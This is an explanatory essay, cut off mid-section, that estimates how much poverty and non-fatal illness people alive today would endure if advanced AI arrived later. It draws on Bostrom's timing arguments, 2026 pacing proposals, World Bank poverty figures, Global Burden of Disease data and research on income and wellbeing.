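# What people alive today would lose in poverty relief and quality of life if advanced AI came later

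## What might people alive today lose if advanced AI comes later?

Advanced AI means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people can. Many of the people building it expect it to speed up medicine and economic growth enormously. Many of them also think it could go badly wrong, and during 2026 a number of them said that development should slow down. If the benefits are real, people would lose something by waiting. People usually measure that loss in deaths, since those who die during a delay miss whatever cures come after it. But most people would live through a delay of a few years, and a great many of them would spend it poor, ill or in pain when they might not have had to.

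### The argument

The case that delay harms living people goes roughly like this:

1. Many people now living live badly. They are poor, ill or in pain.
2. Advanced AI would make many of these lives much better, mostly through new treatments and higher incomes.
3. If advanced AI arrives later, the improvement arrives later too.
4. Someone who spends extra years in poverty or pain that could have ended sooner is worse off for it.
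5. So delay harms people now living.

Hardly anyone disputes that there is a lot of misery in the world or that avoidable years of pain are bad, but it is harder to establish what advanced AI would do about them, and when. Estimating the harm from a delay requires estimates of how large the improvement would be, how probable it is, and how much sooner it would come with AI than without it. A low figure for any of the three shrinks the total. A cure for back pain would be very valuable, but if ordinary medicine would have found it six months after AI did, then even a very long delay in AI would make sufferers wait only six months longer.

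The conclusion is fairly modest, because delay can harm people and still be the right choice, just as a patient can be right to put up with another year of pain while surgeons get better at the operation. It also leaves out everyone born later. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by how it affects particular people, here the ones already alive. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live will worry much more about whether humanity survives than about whether help comes ten years sooner.

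People reject the argument, or think it settles little, for different reasons. Some doubt the gains, because cures and growth also need clinical trials, factories, roads and working governments. Others expect real gains that never reach the poor. Bill Gates, whose foundation funds health and farming projects in poor countries, wrote that AI will be either "the greatest equaliser" or the "worst source of injustice", according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). Some think existing AI could supply most of what poor and ill people need, so waiting for more advanced AI would do them little harm. Many advocates of caution agree that delay hurts people but think the risk of a catastrophe outweighs that harm.

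### Where the argument comes from

This line of thinking goes back to a short passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which is mainly about how much value is lost while humanity delays colonising space. If the aim is to maximise the number of good lives there will ever be, speed matters very little next to safety. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

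Bostrom then considered the view that our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will come to exist, so that extinction is bad only for the people it happens to. Some people alive today might live to enjoy what an advanced civilisation could offer, but only if the technology arrives before they die. On this view, anyone who cares about them must weigh the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all.

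Poverty relief plays almost no part in that passage, where the reason for speed is survival. Bostrom mentions world poverty, hunger and disease as other problems competing for a philanthropist's attention. He considers them tragedies on roughly the same scale as the sudden death of everyone alive, assuming nobody now living would get to use the resources of space. He does observe that extra resources add much less to a person's wellbeing once basic needs are met, which is some reason to expect new wealth to bring the biggest gains to people whose basic needs are unmet.

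*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives much more space to the quality of ordinary lives. It presents a mathematical model of the launch date that would be best for people alive today. (Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for systems that may go far beyond advanced AI.) Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the disease continues in the meantime.

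Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Those who are worse off have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right, and the old and the sick may die before a later, safer attempt. Prioritarians, who hold that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, would therefore favor an earlier launch for everyone.

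This is a claim about what would be good for these people, and they may not agree with it. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who would rather wait, for the sake of a beloved grandchild. A larger problem is that the strongest moral reason for hurrying, that poor people have more to gain, depends on the gains reaching them. The model doesn't examine this economic assumption, and Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would benefit, including whether citizens of the leading country would do better than everyone else.

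Other advocates of speed now give faster medical progress and rising incomes for billions of people as their main reasons. They point out that in nearly every other area of policy we judge decisions by their effects over the next few decades, because we can't predict much beyond that. They also argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would have to be extraordinarily good at science and engineering, so it should also be able to cure diseases and produce abundance.

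The symmetry seems right about capability, but it doesn't show that anyone would use that capability to treat back pain in a poor village, or how long that would take. The point about prediction counts against confident claims about the far future, but it also weakens forecasts of how an economy run on advanced AI would treat the poor thirty years from now, because nobody has seen such an economy yet.

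Some of the people who most want to slow down accept much of the argument against delay. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues in the same essay for slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on making AI safe. So two people can agree about how much living people would lose and still disagree about whether to slow down, because they disagree about how much safer the extra time would make AI.

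### One farmer and a ten-year delay

A farmer might be 30, live on $3 a day and have had back pain for years. The World Bank has set its extreme poverty line at that income, in 2021 prices, since June 2025. She is one of the "people now living" in the argument. The term covers everyone alive when someone decides how fast AI should go, so it excludes a child she has five years after that decision.

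Delay means the number of years by which advanced AI arrives later than it otherwise would, whatever the cause, such as a law, a company's caution or a shortage of chips. Suppose advanced AI would, without delay, change her life in 15 years through an effective treatment for her back and a much higher income. With a ten-year delay, these changes would come in 25 years.

Health economists would measure her loss in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and worse years count for less because you multiply the time by a weight for how good it is. If her life today has a weight of 0.6 and her life after advanced AI would have a weight of 0.9, then living ten years at 0.6 instead of 0.9 is a loss of 3 QALYs. These numbers, like all the others about her, are made up.

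But that sum compares life with advanced AI to her life today, which would have changed anyway. In 15 years her district may have a better road and a clinic with a physiotherapist. The right comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to her without the faster AI. If ordinary progress would have raised her quality of life to 0.75 by then and kept it there, she loses half as much from the delay, 1.5 QALYs. If there is also only a 50% chance that the benefits of advanced AI would have reached her at all, her expected loss is 0.75 QALYs.

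Her loss also depends on discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the further off they are. Some of the usual reasons for discounting don't apply here. For instance, she might die before the benefit comes, but Bostrom counts that risk separately. The remaining reason is impatience, or caring less about a good year only because it is distant. Bostrom's middle setting is a discount rate of 3% a year. The years she loses are 15 to 25 years away, so at that rate they count for a little over half as much as they would now. Her loss comes to about 0.4 QALYs, or five months in full health.

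The estimate fell from 3 QALYs to 0.4 without any change in what advanced AI could do for her at its best. Other choices would raise it. Without discounting, it would be 0.75. The weights may also be too low. Ordinary health QALYs have a maximum weight of 1, whereas Bostrom's weights cover life as a whole and have no upper limit, and one case in the model makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. Some losses would also continue after the AI arrives. If her son leaves school at twelve because she can't do the heavy work, treating her back 13 years later won't give him the schooling he missed.

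How much she would lose from a delay also depends a lot on what other AI can do for her in the meantime. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task such as predicting the weather or the structure of proteins, could keep improving while advanced AI is delayed. General-purpose models already in use can help her too. AsiaOne reports that the Gates Foundation is putting roughly $100 million into AI for agriculture, including an app that gives farmers real-time advice on weather, pests and fertiliser. Any help she gets from such tools during the delay reduces her loss, though advocates of speed doubt that they would help much without general AI to do the rest of the work.

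### Kinds of delay

What the farmer loses also depends on how AI is delayed. The mildest kind of delay is slower development, where companies keep training new models but take longer over each one. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it doesn't mean halting either training or technical progress. The farmer still sees AI improve every year, but more slowly.

People who want to pause AI development or deployment disagree about when to do it. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues for stopping as soon as possible, because once AI can do what people do, it will be worth so much money that companies and their lobbyists won't want to stop. Bostrom leans towards reaching that level quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because safety researchers could then study the real system. A late pause has an advantage for the farmer, since the finished system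 might already be doing medical research under tight restrictions before its full deployment.

Existing models can also stay in use while new ones are delayed. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off the first main stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. That delay takes nothing away from a clinic that already relies on a current model. Suspending an existing model also gets called a delay, but it affects people who depend on today's AI very differently. In the summer of 2026, users lost tools they had been working with when Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026).

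A pause can also delay advanced AI by more or less time than the pause itself lasts. Suppose companies had to wait 90 days before each new model could help build the next, and advanced AI was five models away. The waits would add up to about 15 months. But chips and algorithms may keep improving while development is paused, and companies could then rush to make up some of the lost time. Bostrom warns that this rush might be more dangerous than steady progress. He also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or cause a recession, which would hurt the farmer directly.

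### What people were proposing in late 2026

Most of the proposals were to slow the development of new models. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they weren't asking anyone to use those tools yet. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested US regulations that would control when companies may develop AI above a set level of capability. They had already published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but thought domestic rules might be the better place to start.

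In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). About a week later, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House did not endorse a slower pace. At the end of the month, it gathered technology leaders around a voluntary accord, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

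In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, and set speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei lists poverty reduction among the benefits of AI and calls stopping or pausing its development infeasible and undesirable. The plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

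Others want to stop development entirely. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November, asking a judge to forbid the companies to develop or deploy new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The most sweeping proposal is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

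If pacing works as Amodei hopes, the farmer waits perhaps a year or two longer for the benefits of advanced AI. Under a ban that lasts for generations, she gets none of them, and any improvement in her life has to come from ordinary progress and the AI that already exists.

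## How much poverty and illness is there to relieve, and how fast is it falling anyway?

How much people could lose from a delay depends partly on how much hardship ordinary progress removes before advanced AI arrives. The number of people in extreme poverty has barely changed since 2019, and the amount of non-fatal illness worldwide is growing.

### Who is still poor

In 2026, 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The Bank adjusts for local prices, so $3.00 buys roughly what it would have bought in the United States in 2021. Nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, live on less than $8.30 a day, the poverty line the Bank uses for upper-middle-income countries. A bad harvest or a hospital bill could push most of them back into deeper poverty.

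Many of the extremely poor live far below the line of $3.00 a day. Average consumption among the extremely poor is $1.95 a day, up from $1.80 in 1990, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, and would have to rise by about half to reach the line. Average consumption worldwide rose by about 70% over the same period. This comparison understates the gains of people who were poor, because anyone who escaped extreme poverty dropped out of the average for the extremely poor. But the average for those who remain has fallen over the past decade.

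About seven in ten of the extremely poor live in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank reported that rural parts of the region held 53% of the world's extremely poor in 2023, but only a tenth of its population. According to Our World in Data, the latest figures show that 43% of people in sub-Saharan Africa are extremely poor this year, compared with fewer than 2% in South Asia. More than 80% of South Asians still live on between $3 and $10 a day. The extreme poverty rate is rising in the World Bank's grouping of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan.

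More than half of the extremely poor are children. *Child Poverty*, a World Bank study with UNICEF, estimates that 412 million children lived in extreme poverty in 2024, down from 507 million in 2014. Over three-quarters of them live in sub-Saharan Africa.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) measures poverty by whether people lack things such as schooling, clean water and electricity, rather than by income. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) found 1.2 billion people in acute poverty across 108 countries, and the first rise in that number since the index began in 2010. The number rose by 51.5 million in a year, partly because populations grew, according to The Straits Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026).

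All these figures change when new surveys come in. In March, new data from Pakistan raised the World Bank (2026) estimate of extreme poverty in 2024 by 21 million people. In September, the World Bank (2026) cut its global estimate for the same year by 22.5 million, to 824 million, mostly because a new survey lowered the figure for South Asia. The September cut is larger than the estimated fall between 2024 and 2026, so nobody can be sure that extreme poverty fell in those two years.

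### Why the fall stopped

The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2.3 billion in 1990 to 831 million in 2025. Max Roser's *The end of progress against extreme poverty* puts the average decline at about 115,000 people a day.

Most of the fall in extreme poverty happened in China and India. China had a billion people in extreme poverty in 1990 and almost none by 2015, and India's rapid progress began about a decade after China's, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. Progress in the rest of the world was much more modest. Once almost no one in China was extremely poor, progress there could no longer lower the global figure.

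Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, names eight countries where about half of the remaining poor live. Over the past ten years, poverty has fallen substantially in only one of them, India. It fell slightly in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania, and rose in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan. Between 1980 and 2019, at least 85% of the world's poor lived in countries that had made progress over the previous decade, but more than half now live in countries where extreme poverty has grown.

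Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on a path to bring extreme poverty down to 10% by 2050, and 33 of them suffer from armed conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. This suggests that the remaining poor live in places where any kind of help is hard to deliver, and that may include help from AI. It doesn't prove that these problems keep people poor, since poverty can also make a country harder to govern.

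Population growth makes this worse. In countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, the population grows by nearly 2.5% a year, about five times as fast as elsewhere. A country growing that fast has to cut its poverty rate by about a fortieth every year just to stop the number of poor people from rising.

Economic growth has been too weak to do much more than that. In the World Bank's June 2026 outlook, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls the 2020s "a lost decade" for dozens of developing economies, meaning that they have stopped catching up with rich ones. Nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the income gap since 2019, and a quarter will end 2026 poorer than in 2019, according to Tribune's *World Bank warns 2020s could become a 'lost decade'* (2026). Among fragile and conflict-affected economies, half will end the year poorer than in 2019. The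 pandemic started the trouble and an energy crisis has prolonged it. Government debt is at a record high, and private investment is growing less than half as fast as in the 2010s.

Gill is more hopeful about the 2030s, partly because of AI, clean energy and regional trade. But he says countries need the infrastructure, skills and investment to use AI.

Progress has stalled mainly among the very poorest. The World Bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be in extreme poverty today if it had kept falling at its 2000–13 pace. Poverty at the $4.20 and $8.30 lines kept falling at its earlier pace, according to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026). So ordinary growth is still helping people who are poor but not destitute, and they would lose less from a delay in AI than today's numbers imply.

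### Where poverty is heading

Projections disagree even on whether the number of extremely poor people will rise or fall by 2030. Roser projects 793 million in 2030 and a rise after that. The World Bank's 2026 report projects more extremely poor people in 2030 than today if economies keep growing as they did over the past decade.

Mahler projects that if countries stay on their current paths, the global poverty rate will rise from 10% to about 15% by 2050, adding more than 600 million people. If every country instead reduced poverty as fast as South Korea did, the rate would fall to 1.2%. Hardly any country has matched South Korea's pace, so this is closer to a best case than a forecast.

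Long-range poverty projections mostly extend recent trends. Our World in Data's *Total population living in extreme poverty by world region* (2026), for example, uses economists' growth forecasts up to 2030 and then assumes that incomes grow at their average rate for 2015–2024. Its projections after 2030 therefore don't account for AI of any kind. If narrow AI or today's general models raise farmers' incomes in the 2030s, poverty will be lower than projected even without advanced AI.

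The population figures are uncertain too. Nigeria last held a census in 2006, and *Demographic uncertainty and the future* argues that current population estimates and projected growth may both be much too high for several African countries. If so, the projected rise in the number of poor people is also too high.

### Illness that doesn't kill

The best source on illness is the long-running Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to 375 diseases and injuries. It measures non-fatal illness in years lived with disability (YLDs), calculated as time spent ill multiplied by severity. Someone who loses a fifth of their health for five years accounts for one YLD.

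Illness and injury caused 990 million years lived with disability (YLDs) worldwide in 2023, up from 786 million in 2010, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025). Shared equally, that is about six weeks of full health lost per person each year. The 2023 estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 756 million to 1.28 billion.

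These are the seven largest causes. The last column shows how the rate per person would have changed if the mix of ages had stayed the same.

| Cause | YLDs in 2010 (millions) | YLDs in 2023 (millions) | Change in age-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | 58.6 | 70.4 | −4.9% |
| Depressive disorders | 37.5 | 56.0 | +26.3% |
| Anxiety disorders | 29.3 | 55.4 | +62.8% |
| Falls | 48.6 | 53.1 | −14.3% |
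| Hearing loss | 38.4 | 53.1 | +3.8% |
| Headache disorders | 38.6 | 45.5 | +0.1% |
| Diabetes | 28.5 | 44.2 | +15.8% |

Painful conditions account for a fifth of all non-fatal illness. Back pain, neck pain, osteoarthritis and other muscle and joint disorders cause about 157 million YLDs, and headaches bring the total to just over 200 million. Mental disorders account for another 17% of non-fatal illness, more than any other single group of conditions.

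The age-adjusted rate of illness from all causes rose by 2.3% between 2010 and 2023, which is within the margin of error. Total illness has grown mainly because the world's population has grown and aged. Over the same period, the rate of life lost to early death fell by almost 19%. Medicine and public health have become much better at keeping people alive, but they haven't reduced the amount of illness at a given age.

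Advocates of speed can fairly cite this as evidence that ordinary progress isn't solving chronic illness. But the flat average may not reflect a lack of progress everywhere, because large increases in depression and anxiety offset declines in other conditions. Some of those increases came with the pandemic, and they are hard to measure. Where there is little survey data, researchers use other information to make their estimates. For anxiety, this includes how much people told Gallup pollsters they worry.

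Higher incomes might not help much with mental illness either. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimates that its burden per person is highest in the Netherlands, at nearly three times that of Viet Nam, where it is lowest. Part of that gap may come from differences in diagnosis and surveys. Still, this pattern would be surprising if becoming richer were enough to make people mentally well.

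### How researchers decide how bad an illness is

The severity in a YLD comes from a disability weight, a number between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. (Quality weights, like the ones in the farmer's example, run the other way, so a disability weight of 0.4 roughly matches a quality weight of 0.6.)

To set these weights, researchers gave tens of thousands of people in several countries short spoken descriptions of the symptoms of pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient in each pair was healthier. The more people agreed on an answer, the further apart in severity the researchers took the two conditions to be. They also asked how much illness a health program would have to prevent to be as valuable as one that saves lives, and used the answers to place the conditions on the scale from 0 to 1.

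Many people have several conditions at once, and adding their disability weights could give a loss of more than one year of health per year. Researchers instead multiply the shares of full health that each condition leaves. Someone with two conditions weighted 0.2 and 0.3 keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of full health and loses 0.44, slightly less than the sum of 0.5.

Respondents judged who was healthier, not who was suffering more or had the worse life. A bad back gets the same weight for a desk worker as for a farm laborer. The weights also leave out lost wages and the strain on relatives who provide care. Grief and loneliness count only if they amount to a diagnosable illness. Because the scale stops at 1, it can't represent a state that someone would consider worse than death, which matters if you think the most extreme pain deserves the most attention.

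Severity is also uncertain. A weight for severe anxiety is only useful if you know how many people with anxiety have a severe case. For some mental disorders, that breakdown comes from a 1997 survey of Australians and could easily be wrong for people in rural Ethiopia.

### The most that one year could cost

These figures put an upper limit on part of what people would lose from a delay. Suppose advanced AI could arrive today and immediately lift everyone above $3.00 a day and cure every non-fatal illness. A one-year delay would then add about 811 million person-years of extreme poverty and 990 million years lived with disability (YLDs), or around 2.2 million person-years of poverty and 2.7 million YLDs per day. The illness figure is for 2023, and this year's is probably somewhat higher.

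You can't add person-years of poverty to years lived with disability (YLDs). A person-year of poverty counts the same whether someone lives on $1 a day or $2.90, while YLDs take severity into account. Many people are both poor and ill, so they appear in both totals. Combining the totals would require judging how bad a year of poverty is compared with a year of, say, depression.

The ceiling also depends on the poverty line used. If AI lifted everyone above $8.30 a day, a one-year delay would add 3.7 billion person-years lived below that line. Most of those people, though, would gain less than people escaping extreme poverty.

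Any real technology would take time to roll out, but a slow rollout doesn't necessarily reduce the loss from delay. Suppose AI would lift a fifth of the people now in extreme poverty out of it each year for five years. If it starts a year late, about 162 million more people are poor in each of those years. The total is still 811 million person-years, spread over five years instead of one. It shrinks if some people never benefit, or if they would have escaped poverty anyway during the delay.

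The ceiling covers only poverty and illness. It leaves out deaths and damage that lasts beyond the delay, such as stunted growth in a child who goes hungry at two. It also leaves out improvements to the lives of people who are already healthy and comfortable, which could be a large part of the benefit if the most optimistic predictions about advanced AI are right.

### How the ceiling changes before AI arrives

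On the farmer's timetable, counted from 2026, a ten-year delay would cause losses between 2041 and 2050, so what matters is how much poverty remains in those years.

The table below shows how much that could be. The first row uses a straight line from today's number to Mahler's projection for 2050. The third uses the average rate of decline since 1990, just under 3% a year. The last uses a steady percentage decline to 1.2% of a world population of about 9.7 billion.

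| What happens without advanced AI | Extremely poor people in 2041 | Most that a ten-year delay from 2041 could cost (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries stay on current paths | 1.19 billion | 13.0 billion |
| The number stays at today's level | 811 million | 8.1 billion |
| The number falls at its average pace since 1990 | 520 million | 4.6 billion |
| Every country matches South Korea's pace | 240 million | 1.7 billion |

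People could lose almost eight times as much from the same delay to the same AI in the first row as in the last. This gives advocates of speed a good reason to stress how badly poverty reduction is going. But if conflict and bad government keep poverty high in the first row, they could also stop the benefits of AI from reaching poor people. AI may therefore fall furthest short of its maximum benefit in the scenario where that maximum is highest.

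All four rows also include people who haven't been born yet, whom a person-affecting view leaves out. This makes a big difference because so many of the extremely poor are children. If the number of extremely poor people and their mix of ages stay as they are now, about 340 million of the 811 million in 2041 will be under 15, and so born after 2026. That leaves roughly 470 million who are alive today. Over the decade from 2041, excluding people not yet born would cut the 8.1 billion person-years in the second row by about half. The first row would shrink more, since much of its projected increase comes from population growth.

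Illness may increase, because people now living will be older in 2041, and older people have more back pain, hearing loss and diabetes. If total years lived with disability (YLDs) keep growing as they did from 2010 to 2023, they will reach about 1.4 billion a year by 2041. If treatments now in development helped to reduce the total by 2% a year instead, it would be about 690 million, and the most that people could lose from a year's delay would be about half as large.

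## How can the cost of a year's delay be measured?

Counting years of poverty and illness leaves out damage that outlasts the delay. It also doesn't reflect how much more an extra dollar does for someone living on $3 a day than for someone living on $100. Accounting for either can change the estimated loss by a factor of twenty or more.

### Harm that ends with the delay and harm that doesn't

Most of what people would lose from a delay is the extra time they spend waiting for benefits they eventually get. For example, an adult who has been blind from cataracts for ten years can usually see again after a short operation. If the operation comes a year late, she loses one more year of sight.

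Glaucoma destroys the optic nerve, and existing treatments can only protect the sight that is left. Someone who goes blind from glaucoma while waiting a year for a better treatment stays blind, and if she has 30 years left to live, she loses roughly 30 times as much as the cataract patient. Her blindness is a permanent loss, meaning harm during the delay that later progress may not undo. Untreated diabetes can also cause permanent losses by damaging the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Back pain and depression fall in between. A good treatment could end either after many years, but it wouldn't bring back a career or a marriage that ended in the meantime.

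How much of the loss is permanent also depends on how capable advanced AI turns out to be. If it could find a way to regrow an optic nerve, the glaucoma patient's loss of sight would be temporary. So people who expect more from AI medicine should also expect fewer permanent losses from illness.

The clearest evidence that poverty does lasting damage comes from studies of childhood. Stunted children are much too short for their age, usually because of poor diets and repeated infections in their first two or three years. Between 1969 and 1977, researchers in Guatemala gave young children in two villages a nutritious drink, and children in two other villages a much less nutritious one. John Hoddinott and colleagues traced many of them as adults and reported in 2008 that men who had been given the better drink up to the age of two earned 46% more per hour. Wages didn't rise for women, or for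 men who got the drink only after they turned three. The trial covered only four villages, so differences between the villages may explain some of the gap in wages.

Early help can prevent much of the loss in earnings that follows childhood stunting. In Jamaica in the 1980s, health workers visited the homes of stunted toddlers every week for two years and showed their mothers how to play with them in ways that help children learn. Twenty years later, Paul Gertler and colleagues found that these children earned 25% more than stunted children who had no visits, and about as much as people who had never been stunted. The trial was small, with about 130 children. They got the help before they were four, so the trial doesn't show whether help at thirty could have the same effect.

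Missed schooling is similar. Indonesia built more than 61,000 primary schools between 1973 and 1978. The economist Esther Duflo found that children young enough to use them stayed in school longer and earned more as adults. Children already 12 when the building began gained almost nothing, because the schools came a few years too late.

On a person-affecting view, lasting damage in childhood counts for much only if advanced AI would otherwise be helping poor families within a few years. If it would arrive in 2041 without a delay, every child it could save from stunting that year has yet to be born, and even the youngest people alive today will be about 15 by then, too old for primary school. For people now living, most permanent losses would probably come from illnesses in adulthood. An estimate that also counts future children should include the childhood damage, which could be one of the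 largest items.

### Why the same money matters more to the poor

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $3 a day to $6 adds as much as going from $100 to $200.

A gain is the natural logarithm of the new income divided by the old one, so a doubling is always worth ln(2), or about 0.69 log units. The table shows what an extra $3 a day would be worth to people on different incomes.

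| Income before | Gain from $3 more a day (log units) | Compared with someone on $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.693 | 23 times as much |
| $8.30 | 0.309 | 10 times as much |
| $30 | 0.095 | 3 times as much |
| $100 | 0.030 | the same |

Logarithmic utility implies only that the same amount of money does more good for poorer people. A prioritarian would also give that good extra weight because the recipients are worse off.

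The logarithm is a convenient choice, but some economists think the value of extra money falls faster with income than the logarithm implies. If wellbeing were measured as minus one divided by income, which is another standard assumption, the extra $3 would be worth about 570 times as much to the person on $3 as to the person on $100. The reliability of the figure of 23 therefore depends on the strength of the evidence that wellbeing follows the logarithm.

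### Does wellbeing follow the logarithm?

A logarithmic relationship between income and wellbeing seems to fit people in the United States well. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used more than a million reports of how people felt at that moment. Average wellbeing rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and just as steeply above $80,000 a year as below it.

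That contradicted a 2010 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton that day-to-day happiness stops rising at incomes somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked through the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, they concluded that happiness levels off only for the least happy 20% of people. For that group, more money stops helping at about $100,000, according to Knowledge at Wharton, while for the happiest group, happiness rises faster above that level.

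This is some reason to think that money alone won't do much for people who are deeply unhappy, at least in a rich country. But $100,000 a year is about $270 a day, so the dispute has little bearing on someone who lives on $3 a day.

Comparisons between countries cover a much wider range of incomes. According to the review of past research in *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that roughly the same logarithmic relationship holds across individuals, across countries and over time, with no income at which it stops.

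People disagree about the evidence over time. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people and richer countries are happier, but that Americans hadn't become happier as their country grew richer. The modern version of this Easterlin Paradox is that a country's long-run economic growth doesn't predict how much happier its people become. If that's right, a delay in AI-driven growth might reduce people's happiness very little.

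O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, defends this view, drawing on joint work with Easterlin that covered up to 123 countries. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so O'Connor argues that only trends over a full business cycle or longer can settle the question. The link between growth and happiness was no stronger in 71 less-developed countries than in developed ones, and it was not statistically significant in either group. O'Connor reports that Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell, and that happiness stagnated in India despite rapid growth.

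Nigeria may be a weaker example than it looks, because oil revenue can raise GDP without raising most Nigerians' incomes. The result also depends on which countries are in the sample. O'Connor and Easterlin treat 13 formerly communist countries separately, because their happiness data begin after their economies collapsed and so capture a recovery. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* found that adding one more country to that group largely eliminates the paradox.

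Defenders and critics of the Easterlin paradox disagree about whether economic growth raises happiness, but their estimates of the effect are closer than their papers' titles suggest. O'Connor says that even on the largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise happiness by one point. A century of such growth multiplies income by only about 2.7, so the estimate implies about 0.7 points per doubling of income. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's *The Demise of the Easterlin Paradox* covers 48 nations and finds that 1% growth was followed by a 0.0035-point gain in happiness, or about 0.24 points per doubling. The paper that rejects the paradox therefore finds a smaller effect than the largest estimate from the paradox's defenders.

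The *World Happiness Report* for 2026 puts the gain from doubling a country's GDP at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, according to Index.vn's *Correlation between GDP per capita and life satisfaction*. This may understate the full effect of income, because the calculation counts social support separately, and richer countries may find it easier to provide.

Life satisfaction also differs from feeling good. In Gallup surveys from 2005 to 2011, national income correlated strongly with life satisfaction (0.78), weakly with positive emotions (0.29) and hardly at all with negative ones. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect the links to emotions were weak partly because Gallup asked only yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before. Using more detailed questions in 33 European countries, they link national income to everyday emotions as well. All of those countries are much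 richer than the places where most extremely poor people live.

Trials of cash transfers come closer to the farmer's situation. In rural Kenya, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro studied one-off grants that averaged more than four months of a household's spending. About nine months later, recipient households were spending roughly a fifth more than similar households that hadn't received a grant, and their life satisfaction was 0.17 standard deviations higher. If a standard deviation is about two points on a ten-point scale, as it is in many surveys, that is about a third of a point, which is more than the *World Happiness Report* figure implies for a full doubling of income. When Joel McGuire and colleagues combined 45 studies of cash transfers in poorer countries in 2022, they found a smaller average gain in wellbeing, about a tenth of a standard deviation after two years.

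These trials are good evidence that money makes poor people's lives better, but they may overstate what growth would do. One of the main explanations for the Easterlin Paradox is that people judge their incomes against their neighbors'. A grant puts a family ahead of the people next door, whereas growth that raised every income in the village would not. But a mother who can now feed her children every day is better off, even if her standards have risen and she rates her life no higher in a survey.

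The logarithm seems reasonable for comparing a poor person's gains with a rich person's, but it is less reliable for estimating how much happier a whole country would become.

### Two ways AI could raise an income

The loss from a year's delay depends on whether AI raises incomes once or makes them grow faster. The two cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. In each, a person has 40 years left to live and benefits as soon as AI arrives. Any years AI might add to her life are left out.

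In the first case, AI doubles her income once. A one-year delay cuts her time on the doubled income from 40 years to 39, a loss of 0.69 log units. A cure for a chronic illness works in much the same way, because a year's delay means one more year of illness.

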